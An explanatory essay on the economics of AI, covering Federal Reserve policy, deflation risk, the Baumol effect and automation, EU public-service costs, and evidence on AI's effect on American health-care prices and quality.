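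Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an optimist about AI but wants evidence before changing policy. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, he says the data do not yet show whether productivity growth has picked up for good. The AI boom is already adding to demand, partly because rising AI share prices are encouraging households to spend more. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that several of his colleagues have made a similar point.

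Warsh has set up a Productivity and Jobs Task Force to help the Fed's rate-setting committee judge the effects of AI and other new technologies (Money and Banking, *Productivity and Employment*). At its conference in San Francisco, which he opened on 16 November, he described a favourable scenario in which growth stays above its long-run average, employment is nearly full, and both workers and owners of capital benefit (EconoTimes, *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks*, 2026).

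He also spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint. But, as Rugaber (2026) points out in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, he did not mention AI's effect on inflation. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had said the previous Friday that faster growth could raise interest rates over time even if inflation declined.

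Warsh could therefore be right about inflation but wrong about interest rates. The interest rate borrowers pay is roughly the real rate plus inflation. Suppose a boom raises the real rate from 1% to 3%. If the Fed holds inflation at 2%, borrowers pay about 5%, up from 3% before the boom. If it lets prices fall by 2% a year, as Beckworth suggests, they pay about 1%. Interest rates are therefore more likely to stay low during a lasting boom if prices fall than if the Fed keeps its present target.

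Investors do not seem to expect a boom as large as some technologists predict. Halperin noted in March that the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He argues that the rate would be far higher if investors expected 30% annual growth within a few decades.

Warsh's critics have the stronger case for now. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) describes his view as a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation. By early December, economists widely expected the Fed to raise rates the following week and thought another rise was likely in early 2027, according to *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (International Business Times, 2026).

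In *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, Lichtenberg (2026) warns that higher interest rates would not cool the AI boom and that ordinary people would bear the cost. On a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000, a rate of 7% instead of 6% adds nearly $200 to the monthly payment. People who already have fixed-rate mortgages would not pay more, but first-time buyers and people with credit card debt could.

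### Could AI cause mass deflation?

The Irish economist David McWilliams fears that AI could lead to mass deflation. In an essay that spread widely in February 2026, the research firm Citrini imagined how this might happen. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by automating more. Output keeps growing, but hardly any of the income reaches workers.

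Halperin was not convinced, because somebody receives the income from everything the economy sells. If a company saves $100 in wages, its owners have another $100. But the owners may spend less of it, say $60 where the workers would have spent $95. Total spending doesn't fall if the owners put another $35 into new factories or lend it to somebody who will. If nobody wants to invest it, total spending falls unless the central bank cuts interest rates far enough to revive borrowing.

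Central banks can't cut rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. But if AI is making the economy grow quickly, companies should be eager to invest and real interest rates should be high, which would give the central bank plenty of room to cut. Selgin similarly argues that prices in a good deflation never fall faster than productivity rises, so a downward spiral is implausible. Mass deflation is therefore harder to explain during a lasting AI boom than after a failed one.

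Fisher would have recognised the early stages of such a failure, because he thought the most common cause of excessive debt was a new invention that seemed to promise enormous profits. AI companies are borrowing to build data centres. Halperin mentions that Meta has issued bonds worth about $27 billion, which he believes is the largest sale of its kind. In a paper on AI and monetary policy, Lenzu warns that high share prices and heavy borrowing could make the financial system fragile if AI's gains are smaller than expected or arrive late. Companies might then sell assets to repay their loans, much as in Fisher's first step, while AI continued to replace workers.

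A long fall in total spending would also make government debt harder to manage. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, roughly what the United States owes now, pays 3.5% interest and otherwise balances its budget. If GDP in money terms grows by 4% a year, the debt falls to 95% of GDP after ten years. This holds whether the 4% comes from 2% growth and 2% inflation or from Beckworth's faster growth and falling prices. But if prices fall by 3% a year while output grows by 2%, GDP in money terms shrinks by about 1% a year. The debt then rises to 156% of GDP over the same period, or 122% if the government can cut its average interest rate to 1%.

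The American government would struggle to balance the rest of its budget, because laid-off workers would pay less tax and need more support. It could pay for some of that support with newly created money, as Musk suggests. This would carry less risk of inflation than usual during a mass deflation, and it would be one way to bring about the reflation Fisher proposed.

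## Why services grow dearer and whether automation stops it

Debtors have reason to fear falling prices, but people who buy health care, schooling or legal advice have mostly had to cope with rising ones. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, compared American prices in 1950 and 2016 after removing general inflation:

| | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 |
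| Schools | 534 |
| Health care | more than 300 |
| Legal, accounting and other professional services | more than 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| New cars | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

Cars got cheaper while car repairs got more expensive. The economist William Baumol had explained this pattern half a century earlier, and his explanation is useful for judging how much AI can change it.

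### One wage, two rates of progress

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In one, labour is only a means of making the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In the other, the labour is more or less what the customer is paying for. A school can halve the teaching hours per pupil by doubling its class sizes, but parents will think the teaching has got worse.

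Workers can change jobs, so pay in the two sectors has to rise roughly together. Let W be the wage in both, a and b the output per hour in the slow and fast sectors at the start, and g_slow and g_fast their rates of productivity growth. If labour is the only cost, then after t years:

cost of the slow sector's service = W ÷ (a × e^(g_slow × t))

cost of the fast sector's product = W ÷ (b × e^(g_fast × t))

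Dividing the first line by the second gives the relative price:

relative price = (b ÷ a) × e^((g_fast − g_slow) × t)

The wage cancels out, so the service's relative price rises at the difference between the two sectors' productivity growth rates, regardless of pay or general inflation. Baumol assumed that the slow sector's productivity was constant, so g_slow is zero in his model. If the difference is 3% a year, the relative price doubles in about 23 years.

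In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, everyone earns $20 an hour. Half make lamps and half give lessons, each producing one an hour, so a lamp and a lesson both cost $20. Twenty-three years later, a lamp-maker produces two lamps an hour and everyone earns $40. A lamp still costs $20, but a lesson now costs $40 because it still takes an hour to give.

The town can still have more lessons than before. It used to get 50 lamps and 50 lessons an hour. If ten lamp-makers become tutors, it gets 80 lamps and 60 lessons. A lesson trades for more lamps only because lamps have become easier to make. Helland and Tabarrok therefore dislike the usual name, "cost disease", and call it the Baumol effect.

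But for someone in the town whose pay has stayed at $20 an hour, a lesson now costs two hours of work instead of one. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, raises the question of what to do about poorer people who can no longer afford such services as inequality grows. One answer is transfers to pay for the lessons, which the town can afford because it is richer as a whole.

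Baumol expected buyers to give up services they could easily do without, as most rich families gave up large houses full of servants, while services they couldn't do without would absorb more and more of the workforce. If the town insisted on one lesson for every lamp, after 23 years two-thirds of its workers would have to teach, and its growth rate would have dropped from 1.5% to 1%.

### Is Baumol right?

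In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested the theory on American industries over the second half of the twentieth century. Prices rose faster in industries where productivity grew more slowly, almost percentage point for percentage point. Output in these industries also grew more slowly, and the economy's overall productivity growth slowed as spending shifted towards them.

Helland and Tabarrok found a similar pattern in 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. Prices rose fastest in industries that were in the bottom quarter for productivity growth and the top quarter for the share of workers with a college education. Bus driving has not become much more productive, but its price has risen less steeply because drivers' pay has grown slowly. Baumol's assumption of a single wage is therefore a simplification. If AI held down graduates' pay, law and accounting could get cheaper even without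 becoming more productive. If pay rose for electricians and carers, as it does for manual workers in the Anthropic scenarios, their services would get more expensive.

Some of the correlation may come from measurement error, because statisticians who overstate the rise in an industry's prices also understate its productivity growth. This is a particular problem in health care, where they can mistake better treatment for a higher price. But measurement error can hardly explain why appliance prices fell to a seventh of their old level while tuition rose nearly sixfold.

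Helland and Tabarrok also tested two other explanations, regulation and market concentration. They found little sign that prices rose faster in industries where federal regulation had grown more. Prices did rise slightly faster where the four largest firms had gained market share, but this result depended entirely on tobacco and on petroleum and coal products. They accept that Baumol's theory does not explain everything. For example, New York and Los Angeles pay two to ten times as much for a subway line as cities in other developed countries, which Helland and Tabarrok blame on labour contracts and legal obstacles.

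Bryan Caplan, Tabarrok's colleague at George Mason University, accepts their facts but rejects their interpretation in a post on Econlib. He argues that heavy government spending on education and health care raises demand for teachers and doctors, and therefore their pay. He thinks prices could easily fall by half or more if customers paid the full cost themselves, and he doubts that the Baumol effect explains even half of the price increase in these two sectors.

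Caplan also argues that a rule can push prices up without getting stricter. His example is a rent cap of $500 a month, imposed in 1960 when rents were far lower. It does nothing at first, then causes a housing shortage once market rents pass $500. In the same way, a law that stops nurses from selling care directly to patients matters more as doctors become more expensive. A test for growing regulation would not detect this effect.

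Tabarrok replied that he wanted to explain why some prices had risen while others had fallen. Letting in more immigrants, he said, would make doctors cheaper, but it would make cars cheaper too. Caplan answered that immigration would lower prices more in industries that rely heavily on labour, and proposed testing whether prices had risen most where governments paid the largest share.

Caplan is right that unchanging rules can cause rising prices, and Helland and Tabarrok's test can't rule this out. But government money is a poor explanation for why the price of car repairs rose by three-quarters. Abolishing a bad licensing law might also cause a large one-time drop in prices, after which they could start rising again.

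In a survey of leading American economists reported in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, 59% agreed with Baumol that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services more expensive. William Nordhaus disagreed, saying the effect could go either way depending on the demand for labour. Caroline Hoxby thought economists greatly overstated the effect's importance in education, and David Cutler was unsure because health care has had a lot of technological change.

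### A single cut or a lasting change

AI could lower the cost of a service once, or it could permanently speed up the service's productivity growth. A law firm that starts using AI to draft contracts cuts its costs once. To keep its productivity growing faster, it would have to find comparable savings every year.

If AI cuts the price of a service by 60% and the old 3% drift then resumes, the price is back where it started after about 31 years:

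0.4 × 1.03^31 ≈ 1

The table compares this with two lasting changes. In one, the service's productivity starts growing as fast as the rest of the economy's. In the other, it grows fast enough that the service's relative price falls by 2% a year.

| Years from now | No AI | 60% cut, then 3% drift | Productivity keeps pace | Price falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
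| 10 | 134 | 54 | 100 | 82 |
| 31 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 60 | 589 | 236 | 100 | 30 |

The single cut still helps after 31 years, because the price would otherwise have been 250. For someone who needs the service within the next three decades, it is even better than keeping pace. But a government that abolished a benefit because the service had become cheap might have to restore it a generation later.

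AI could also speed up the drift. If it raised productivity much more in factories, warehouses and software than in schools and hospitals, the gap might widen from 3% to 6% a year, and a 60% cut would be undone in less than 16 years. Tabarrok does not expect the long-run trends to reverse until AI and robots improve services faster than manufacturing. Caplan expects education to barely change even then, because schools that depend on government money have little reason to cut costs.

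### The tasks that people still do

Services that use AI might not get much cheaper every year, even though AI itself does. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained why in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which applied Baumol's idea to individual tasks. If tasks complement each other, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's chain, the tasks that people still do take a growing share of the cost.

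A medical visit might cost $100, of which $80 pays for record-keeping, diagnosis and paperwork and $20 for a physical examination. If AI does the first three tasks for a tenth of the cost, the visit costs $28, and the examination is 71% of that. Another 90% fall in the cost of AI lowers the total only to $20.80. The examination is then 96% of the cost, so the price of a visit depends almost entirely on the examiner's pay.

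For the price to keep falling, machines have to take over parts of the examination too. A lasting change in productivity may therefore be a series of one-time cuts, each removing some of the remaining human work. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, labour's share of income can settle at a stable level instead of vanishing. Machines do more and more tasks, but each automated task takes up a smaller share of total spending.

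### When machines can do every task

This kind of bottleneck disappears once machines can do the remaining tasks affordably. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens if AI and the robots it controls can eventually do all work and computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics is too.

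In this model, machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, even if they do it inefficiently. If some of it were still done only by people, their fixed supply of labour would hold back an economy that was otherwise growing fast. The value of their work would rise until it was worth using huge amounts of computing power to replace them.

People can still work alongside the machines, and their wage becomes

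wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

A nurse earns $40 an hour if the computing power and energy needed to replace an hour of the nurse's work could otherwise produce $40 of goods. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy grows with its computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

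This would also end the Baumol effect. Lessons became more expensive in the town because tutors' pay doubled along with the output of lamps. If pay stops rising, the cost of work that people still do themselves stops rising too. Owners of computing power could then buy more and more human services, but people living on wages would gain nothing from that growth unless the state shared it.

Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they would be without such AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that today's economy is already partly automated, so full automation might leave workers worse off than they are now. They add that rare materials could still limit growth, and that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid the value of what they produce.

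They also expect a slow transition, citing Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimate that people will remain cheaper than machines for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halves every year. AI model prices have recently fallen faster than that, but companies also have to pay to install and adapt a system. Until machines can do the remaining work cheaply, the bottleneck model is the better guide to what services will cost.

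### Paying for a person

Some services may stay expensive because customers want a human being. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators value the athletes' struggle. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace the Olympic final.

The economist Alex Imas expects such preferences to become more important. In the essay *What Will Be Scarce?*, he argues that as AI makes standard products abundant, people will spend more of their income on what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing the service is part of its value. This could include teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. His earlier experiments with Kristóf Madarász, described in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people would pay more for something when others wanted it but could not have it. Automation can't remove this kind of scarcity,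 because a concert, for example, has only so many front-row seats.

Restrepo doubts that people prefer human providers so strongly. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This seems convincing for medicine, since patients mainly want to get well, but less convincing for a visit to a lonely grandmother.

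If Imas is right, the relational sector would provide jobs, and Baumol's model would describe its prices well. An hour of someone's company takes an hour to provide, so it gets more expensive whenever wages rise elsewhere. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that a performance of a Beethoven string quartet, which takes four players 40 minutes, cost 23 times as much in wages in 2010 as in 1826, after inflation. But buyers may have a cheap alternative, just as music lovers can buy a recording for $10 or less.

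Poor households could therefore end up with AI tutors and carers while richer households pay for human ones. A child who would otherwise have no tutor might still be much better off, but a nursing home resident would lose out if AI replaced human carers who had become too expensive to keep.

### Why automation can make public services dearer

In Europe, the state pays for most health care and education, so rising costs in these services increase government spending. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues model this for the 27 EU countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). Wages make up 78% of the cost of public services but only 46% of costs in the rest of the economy, so public services become relatively more expensive when automation raises wages.

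In the model's main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12% and wages by 2.8%, while the relative cost of a unit of public services rises by 1.5%. Even if machines take over another 5% of tasks in public services too, their relative cost still rises by about 0.9%, according to the model's formula. It falls only if that share exceeds about 8.4%, so the public sector would have to automate much faster than private companies.

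What happens to the budget depends mostly on how much service the government provides:

| EU, main scenario | Services grow with demand | Services stay at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Change in the deficit, as a share of the economy's output | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

Public services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit as a share of the economy. A richer country can therefore afford to expand public services at existing tax rates, but by less than its citizens would want.

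The Baumol effect accounts for less than 0.1 points of the 0.87-point increase. Almost all the rest comes from automation shifting income from labour, which EU governments tax at about 37%, to capital, which they tax at about 20%. Faster automation in public services makes them cheaper, but it also shifts more income to capital, and the deficit still rises if services grow with demand.

These results assume that companies can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged cost and that the owners of that capital live in the EU. If foreign investors owned all the added capital and paid their taxes in their own countries, the deficit would rise by 2.9 points, even if services stayed at today's level. That is a real possibility for countries that buy their AI from American companies.

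The calculation assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, their cost would fall by about 2 points relative to output, more than enough to cover the 0.87. The government could then pay for the extra services without raising taxes, but only because benefits would fall behind other incomes, as they do in the American budget projections.

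## Whether AI lowers the cost of health care

Health care is the largest of the services whose prices have risen faster than prices in the rest of the economy. Americans spent $5.3 trillion on it in 2024, or 18% of GDP, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. AI could lower the price of care, improve care at the same price, or give free advice that replaces some visits. So far there is good evidence only that AI improves care, and some of the AI tools hospitals have adopted most widely seem to be raising bills.

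### What the money pays for

The official accounts divide spending by who receives it. Hospitals got $1.6 trillion in 2024, doctors and clinics $1.1 trillion, and sellers of prescription drugs $467 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Healthcare Spending Jumped to $5.3 Trillion, or 18% of Economy, in 2024* (2026). But a hospital bill covers nurses, billing clerks and scanners, so it is hard to tell from these figures which work AI could do.

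The table gives a rough breakdown by type of cost. The figure for administration, more than $1 trillion a year, comes from the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Joshua Gottlieb and colleagues estimated doctors' earnings from tax records, and the figure for nurses is their number multiplied by their average pay. The rows overlap slightly because doctors and nurses also do paperwork.

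| | Share of US health spending | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | about 20% | Book visits, write notes, prepare bills, request and review approvals |
| Doctors' own earnings | about 9% | Read some scans, suggest diagnoses, renew routine prescriptions |
| Registered nurses' pay | about 6% | Monitor patients at home, but not wash, lift or inject them |
| Prescription drugs | about 9% | Help to find new drugs, with little effect on the price of existing ones |
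| New buildings and equipment, and research | about 5% | Speed up some research |

The other half goes to other costs, such as care workers, technicians, dentists, supplies and running buildings. If AI did half of all doctors' work for free and fees fell to match, total spending would drop by less than 5%. Halving administrative costs would save about twice as much.

### One visit, from booking to bill

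Suppose a woman with high blood pressure sees her doctor. Software books the appointment. An AI scribe listens to the conversation and drafts the medical note, which saves the doctor some typing. Other software reads the note and proposes a billing level from 1 to 5, depending on how complex the visit was. Medicare pays roughly $90 for a level 3 visit, $130 for level 4 and $180 for level 5. If the doctor orders a scan, the clinic may have to ask her insurer for permission, a step called prior authorisation.

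If an AI scribe saves a minute of the doctor's time, worth perhaps $3, the clinic keeps the savings because its fee doesn't depend on how long the note took to write. If the scribe also produces a fuller note that moves the visit from billing level 4 to level 5, the fee rises by $50, and a patient who pays 20% of her bills owes another $10.

Even when a fee falls, patients may save little, because households finance only 28% of American health spending, according to CHCF (2026), a Californian health foundation.

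### What AI scribes do to time and to bills

AI scribes save clinicians a little time. A study of five American health systems covered 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 got access to a scribe. Access cut documentation time by 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, ReachMD reports. That is less than a minute per patient for a doctor who sees 20 people in that time. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, reports that only 32% of users turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits, and that those who did saved more time.

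A randomised trial found a similarly modest effect. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time spent writing notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

The best study of billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. They measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Adopters billed 0.04 units more per visit, saw 0.8 more patients a week, and did not have more claims refused. Together, the extra patients and higher billing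 per visit were worth $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare rates.

Billing per visit rose by only about $1.30. A clinic would gain that much per visit, on average, if it billed one visit in 40 at the next level up. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so the same increase everywhere would add $1.3 billion at Medicare rates, or 0.025% of health spending. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the researchers could not tell whether the higher bills reflected more care, more accurate records or exaggeration.

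*Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the non-profit Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites a higher figure, from a hospital group whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month after it adopted a scribe. That is four times the San Francisco figure, but it comes from a document promoting the scribe. If all of the country's million or so doctors billed that much more, health spending would rise by about $12 billion a year, or 0.2%. At Providence, another large health system, billing rose with scribe use but the number of appointments per day did not, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*.

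Insurers blame AI for more aggressive billing. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimates that it may have added $2.3 billion to spending nationwide. A later BCBSA analysis, reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), put the cost at $942 million over two years. One of its examples is anaemia after childbirth, which some hospitals began to record much more often without giving the treatment insurers would have expected.

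Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The AHA says that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and that billing guidelines also changed. It also accuses insurers of exaggerating their members' illnesses to get larger payments from Medicare.

Both sides have money at stake, and a nationwide rise in billing doesn't show how much AI contributed. The San Francisco study is more convincing because it compares similar doctors with and without the software. The two sides seem to disagree less in private. Trang (2026), in *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, reports that investors, insurers and providers at a closed meeting all accepted that the scribes were raising costs. Higher bills aren't necessarily dishonest, since tired doctors may have been leaving out diagnoses they could have charged for. But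 a more complete record doesn't make a patient better off if the treatment is the same as before.

### When both sides automate

Insurers have responded with their own software. Many now flag unusual bills for level 4 and 5 visits and pay them at one level lower, which reduces the payment by about $50 on average, according to the Advisory Board (2026).

Suppose a clinic and an insurer each buy software for $2 a visit. The clinic's software bills a $130 visit at $180, and the insurer's software cuts the bill back to $130. The clinic still receives $130, but together they have spent $4. If the insurer stopped using its software, it would pay the extra $50, while a clinic that stopped and billed honestly might get only $90 for a $130 visit. PHTI warns that small and rural providers, which are less likely to have these tools, could have their payments reduced in this way.

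Prior authorisation has the same problem. PHTI reports that each round of requests costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. AI could increase the number of rounds because, as one provider told the institute, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions." If a disputed scan takes two rounds at a combined $70 each, the total is $140. If AI cuts the cost of a round to $20 but the provider's and insurer's programs go nine rounds, the total is $180, even though each department can truthfully report that it now handles a request for much less.

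UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. These savings equal 0.03% of national health spending, and they go to the companies first. PHTI finds no evidence yet that the average cost of handling a claim, including the price of the AI, has fallen.

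Earlier forecasts were much more optimistic. In *Solving Baumol's Cost Disease, in Healthcare* (2020), Pande, who worked at Andreessen's investment firm, expected AI to make medical services more like factory goods, starting with billing. In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), Nikhil Sahni and colleagues estimated that existing AI could cut American health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year, within five years. The estimate assumed wide adoption, and three years later no saving of that kind is visible.

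Jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025). Ageing populations explain much of this growth, which might have been even faster without AI.

### Better screening at the same price

The strongest evidence that AI improves care comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

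| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. In interim results from the same trial, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

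The trial did not measure the price of screening, and Swedish women already pay nothing for it. Any saving would go to the regional governments that fund the service, and it would be much smaller than 44% because someone still has to run the clinic and position the patient. If reading made up a fifth of the cost of a mammogram, 44% fewer readings would lower the total by about 9%, before the cost of the software. A region that is short of radiologists would probably use the time saved to see other patients.

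American women have even less reason to expect a cheaper mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each image, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, has charged women $40 extra for an AI analysis.

AI may improve care most where doctors are scarce. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The company that ran the clinics built the assistant with OpenAI, so this evidence is less independent than the Swedish trial's.

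### A four-dollar prescription

Utah has come closer to showing a lower price. In January 2026 it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, such as those for blood pressure and diabetes. The patient answers questions, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The program excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

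Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals reduces oversight in stages. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, then check the decisions for the next 1,000 afterwards. (Some accounts apply the 250-patient threshold to each class of drug.) After five months the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They rejected the other 9%, which is a good reason to keep doctors involved for now. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, whose AI is being tested, and the state has started an independent review.

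Patients first paid $4 per AI prescription renewal, a fee that covered identity checks and medical records, according to Medical Economics (2026). Renewals are now free in Utah, while a video visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39 or the patient's usual insurance charge, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. For someone who would otherwise have paid for that visit, the price has fallen by at least 90%.

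Many patients would not have paid for a visit, though. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinics commonly renew prescriptions from a queue, with little individual review. The patient still has to buy the drug, and a young company may be giving renewals away to attract customers.

In October, Utah allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments.

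These pilots are possible because Utah can suspend the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed clinicians. Elsewhere, a doctor has to approve each decision, so the price can't fall below the cost of the doctor's time. Liability also limits how far the price can fall. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors who use AI scribes, however, usually remain responsible for the notes. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) warns that scribes can make mistakes that are hard to detect, so a careful doctor has to spend some of the time saved on checking.

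### Cheaper treatment, more treatment

Even if the price of a treatment falls, total spending can rise because more people get it. Antonio Legorreta and colleagues found this when they studied a Pennsylvania health plan that adopted keyhole surgery for gallstones around 1990. The cost of each operation fell by about a quarter. But the new method was much less painful, so surgeons operated on nearly 60% more patients, and the plan's spending on gallbladder disease rose by 11%.

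In *Income, Insurance, and Technology* (2009), Sheila Smith, Joseph Newhouse and Mark Freeland attributed between 27% and 48% of the growth in American health spending since 1960 to new technology. The Fiscal Times reports that greater use of care and more complex care accounted for half of the rise in spending in 2024, and higher prices for about a third.

AI could do the same for high blood pressure. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control. If AI halved the cost of managing each patient and three times as many people got treatment, spending on that treatment would rise by 50%. The extra spending could be worthwhile because many of those people would avoid strokes, but it would not make health care cheaper for the people who fund it.

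How insurers pay for AI greatly affects whether it lowers the cost of care. American insurers mostly pay a fee for each service. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that this is a bad fit for software, which can deliver almost unlimited services at little extra cost. Suppose an insurer pays $20 each time an AI checks a patient's blood pressure and adjusts the dose. Weekly checks would cost the insurer $1,040 a year, twice the price of four ordinary visits at $130 each, even if each check cost the provider only 50 cents.

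Paying a fixed sum per patient removes the incentive to bill for more checks, but it has not been enough to get doctors to replace their usual care with digital tools. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts rewarded them for controlling costs. Only a third had adopted digital tools for a common chronic condition, and those that had used them in addition to their usual care.

Medicare started a more promising experiment in July 2026. Its ACCESS programme pays more than 150 organisations fairly low amounts to manage chronic conditions, and withholds half of the money until patients' health improves. The organisations can use people or software, so they profit by finding the cheaper method that works. Insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt something similar by 2028. ACCESS is too new to have shown savings.

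### Where patients pay for themselves

Insurance rarely covers laser eye surgery, so clinics compete for patients who pay with their own money. American clinics charged an average of just over $2,000 per eye in the late 1990s, cut prices during a price war around 2001, and charged about $2,200 around 2020. After inflation, the price fell by about a third in two decades, while the surgery improved. Most other medical care became more expensive over the same period.

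This gives some support to Caplan's view that health care would be cheaper if patients paid for it themselves. But laser eye surgery is unusually easy to shop for, because it is much the same everywhere, nobody needs it urgently, and patients can keep wearing glasses if the price is too high.

Veterinary care is a less encouraging comparison. Few American pet owners have insurance, yet Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta found in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?* (2017) that spending on pets' health had grown about as fast as spending on people's. Owners wanted new treatments for their pets, much as patients want them for themselves.

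Direct payment also excludes people who can't afford the care. Surgery on both eyes costs about $4,400, roughly a quarter of the average annual income of the poorest fifth of American households.

### Free advice

Chatbots already give medical advice for free. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about their health. Some of them must have avoided a visit to the doctor, and others may have gone because the chatbot told them to. Without knowing how many did each, we can't tell whether chatbots have reduced the demand for care.

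A chatbot with good medical knowledge can still fail to help the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in less than 35%, and did no better than people who used a search engine or their own judgement. The chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

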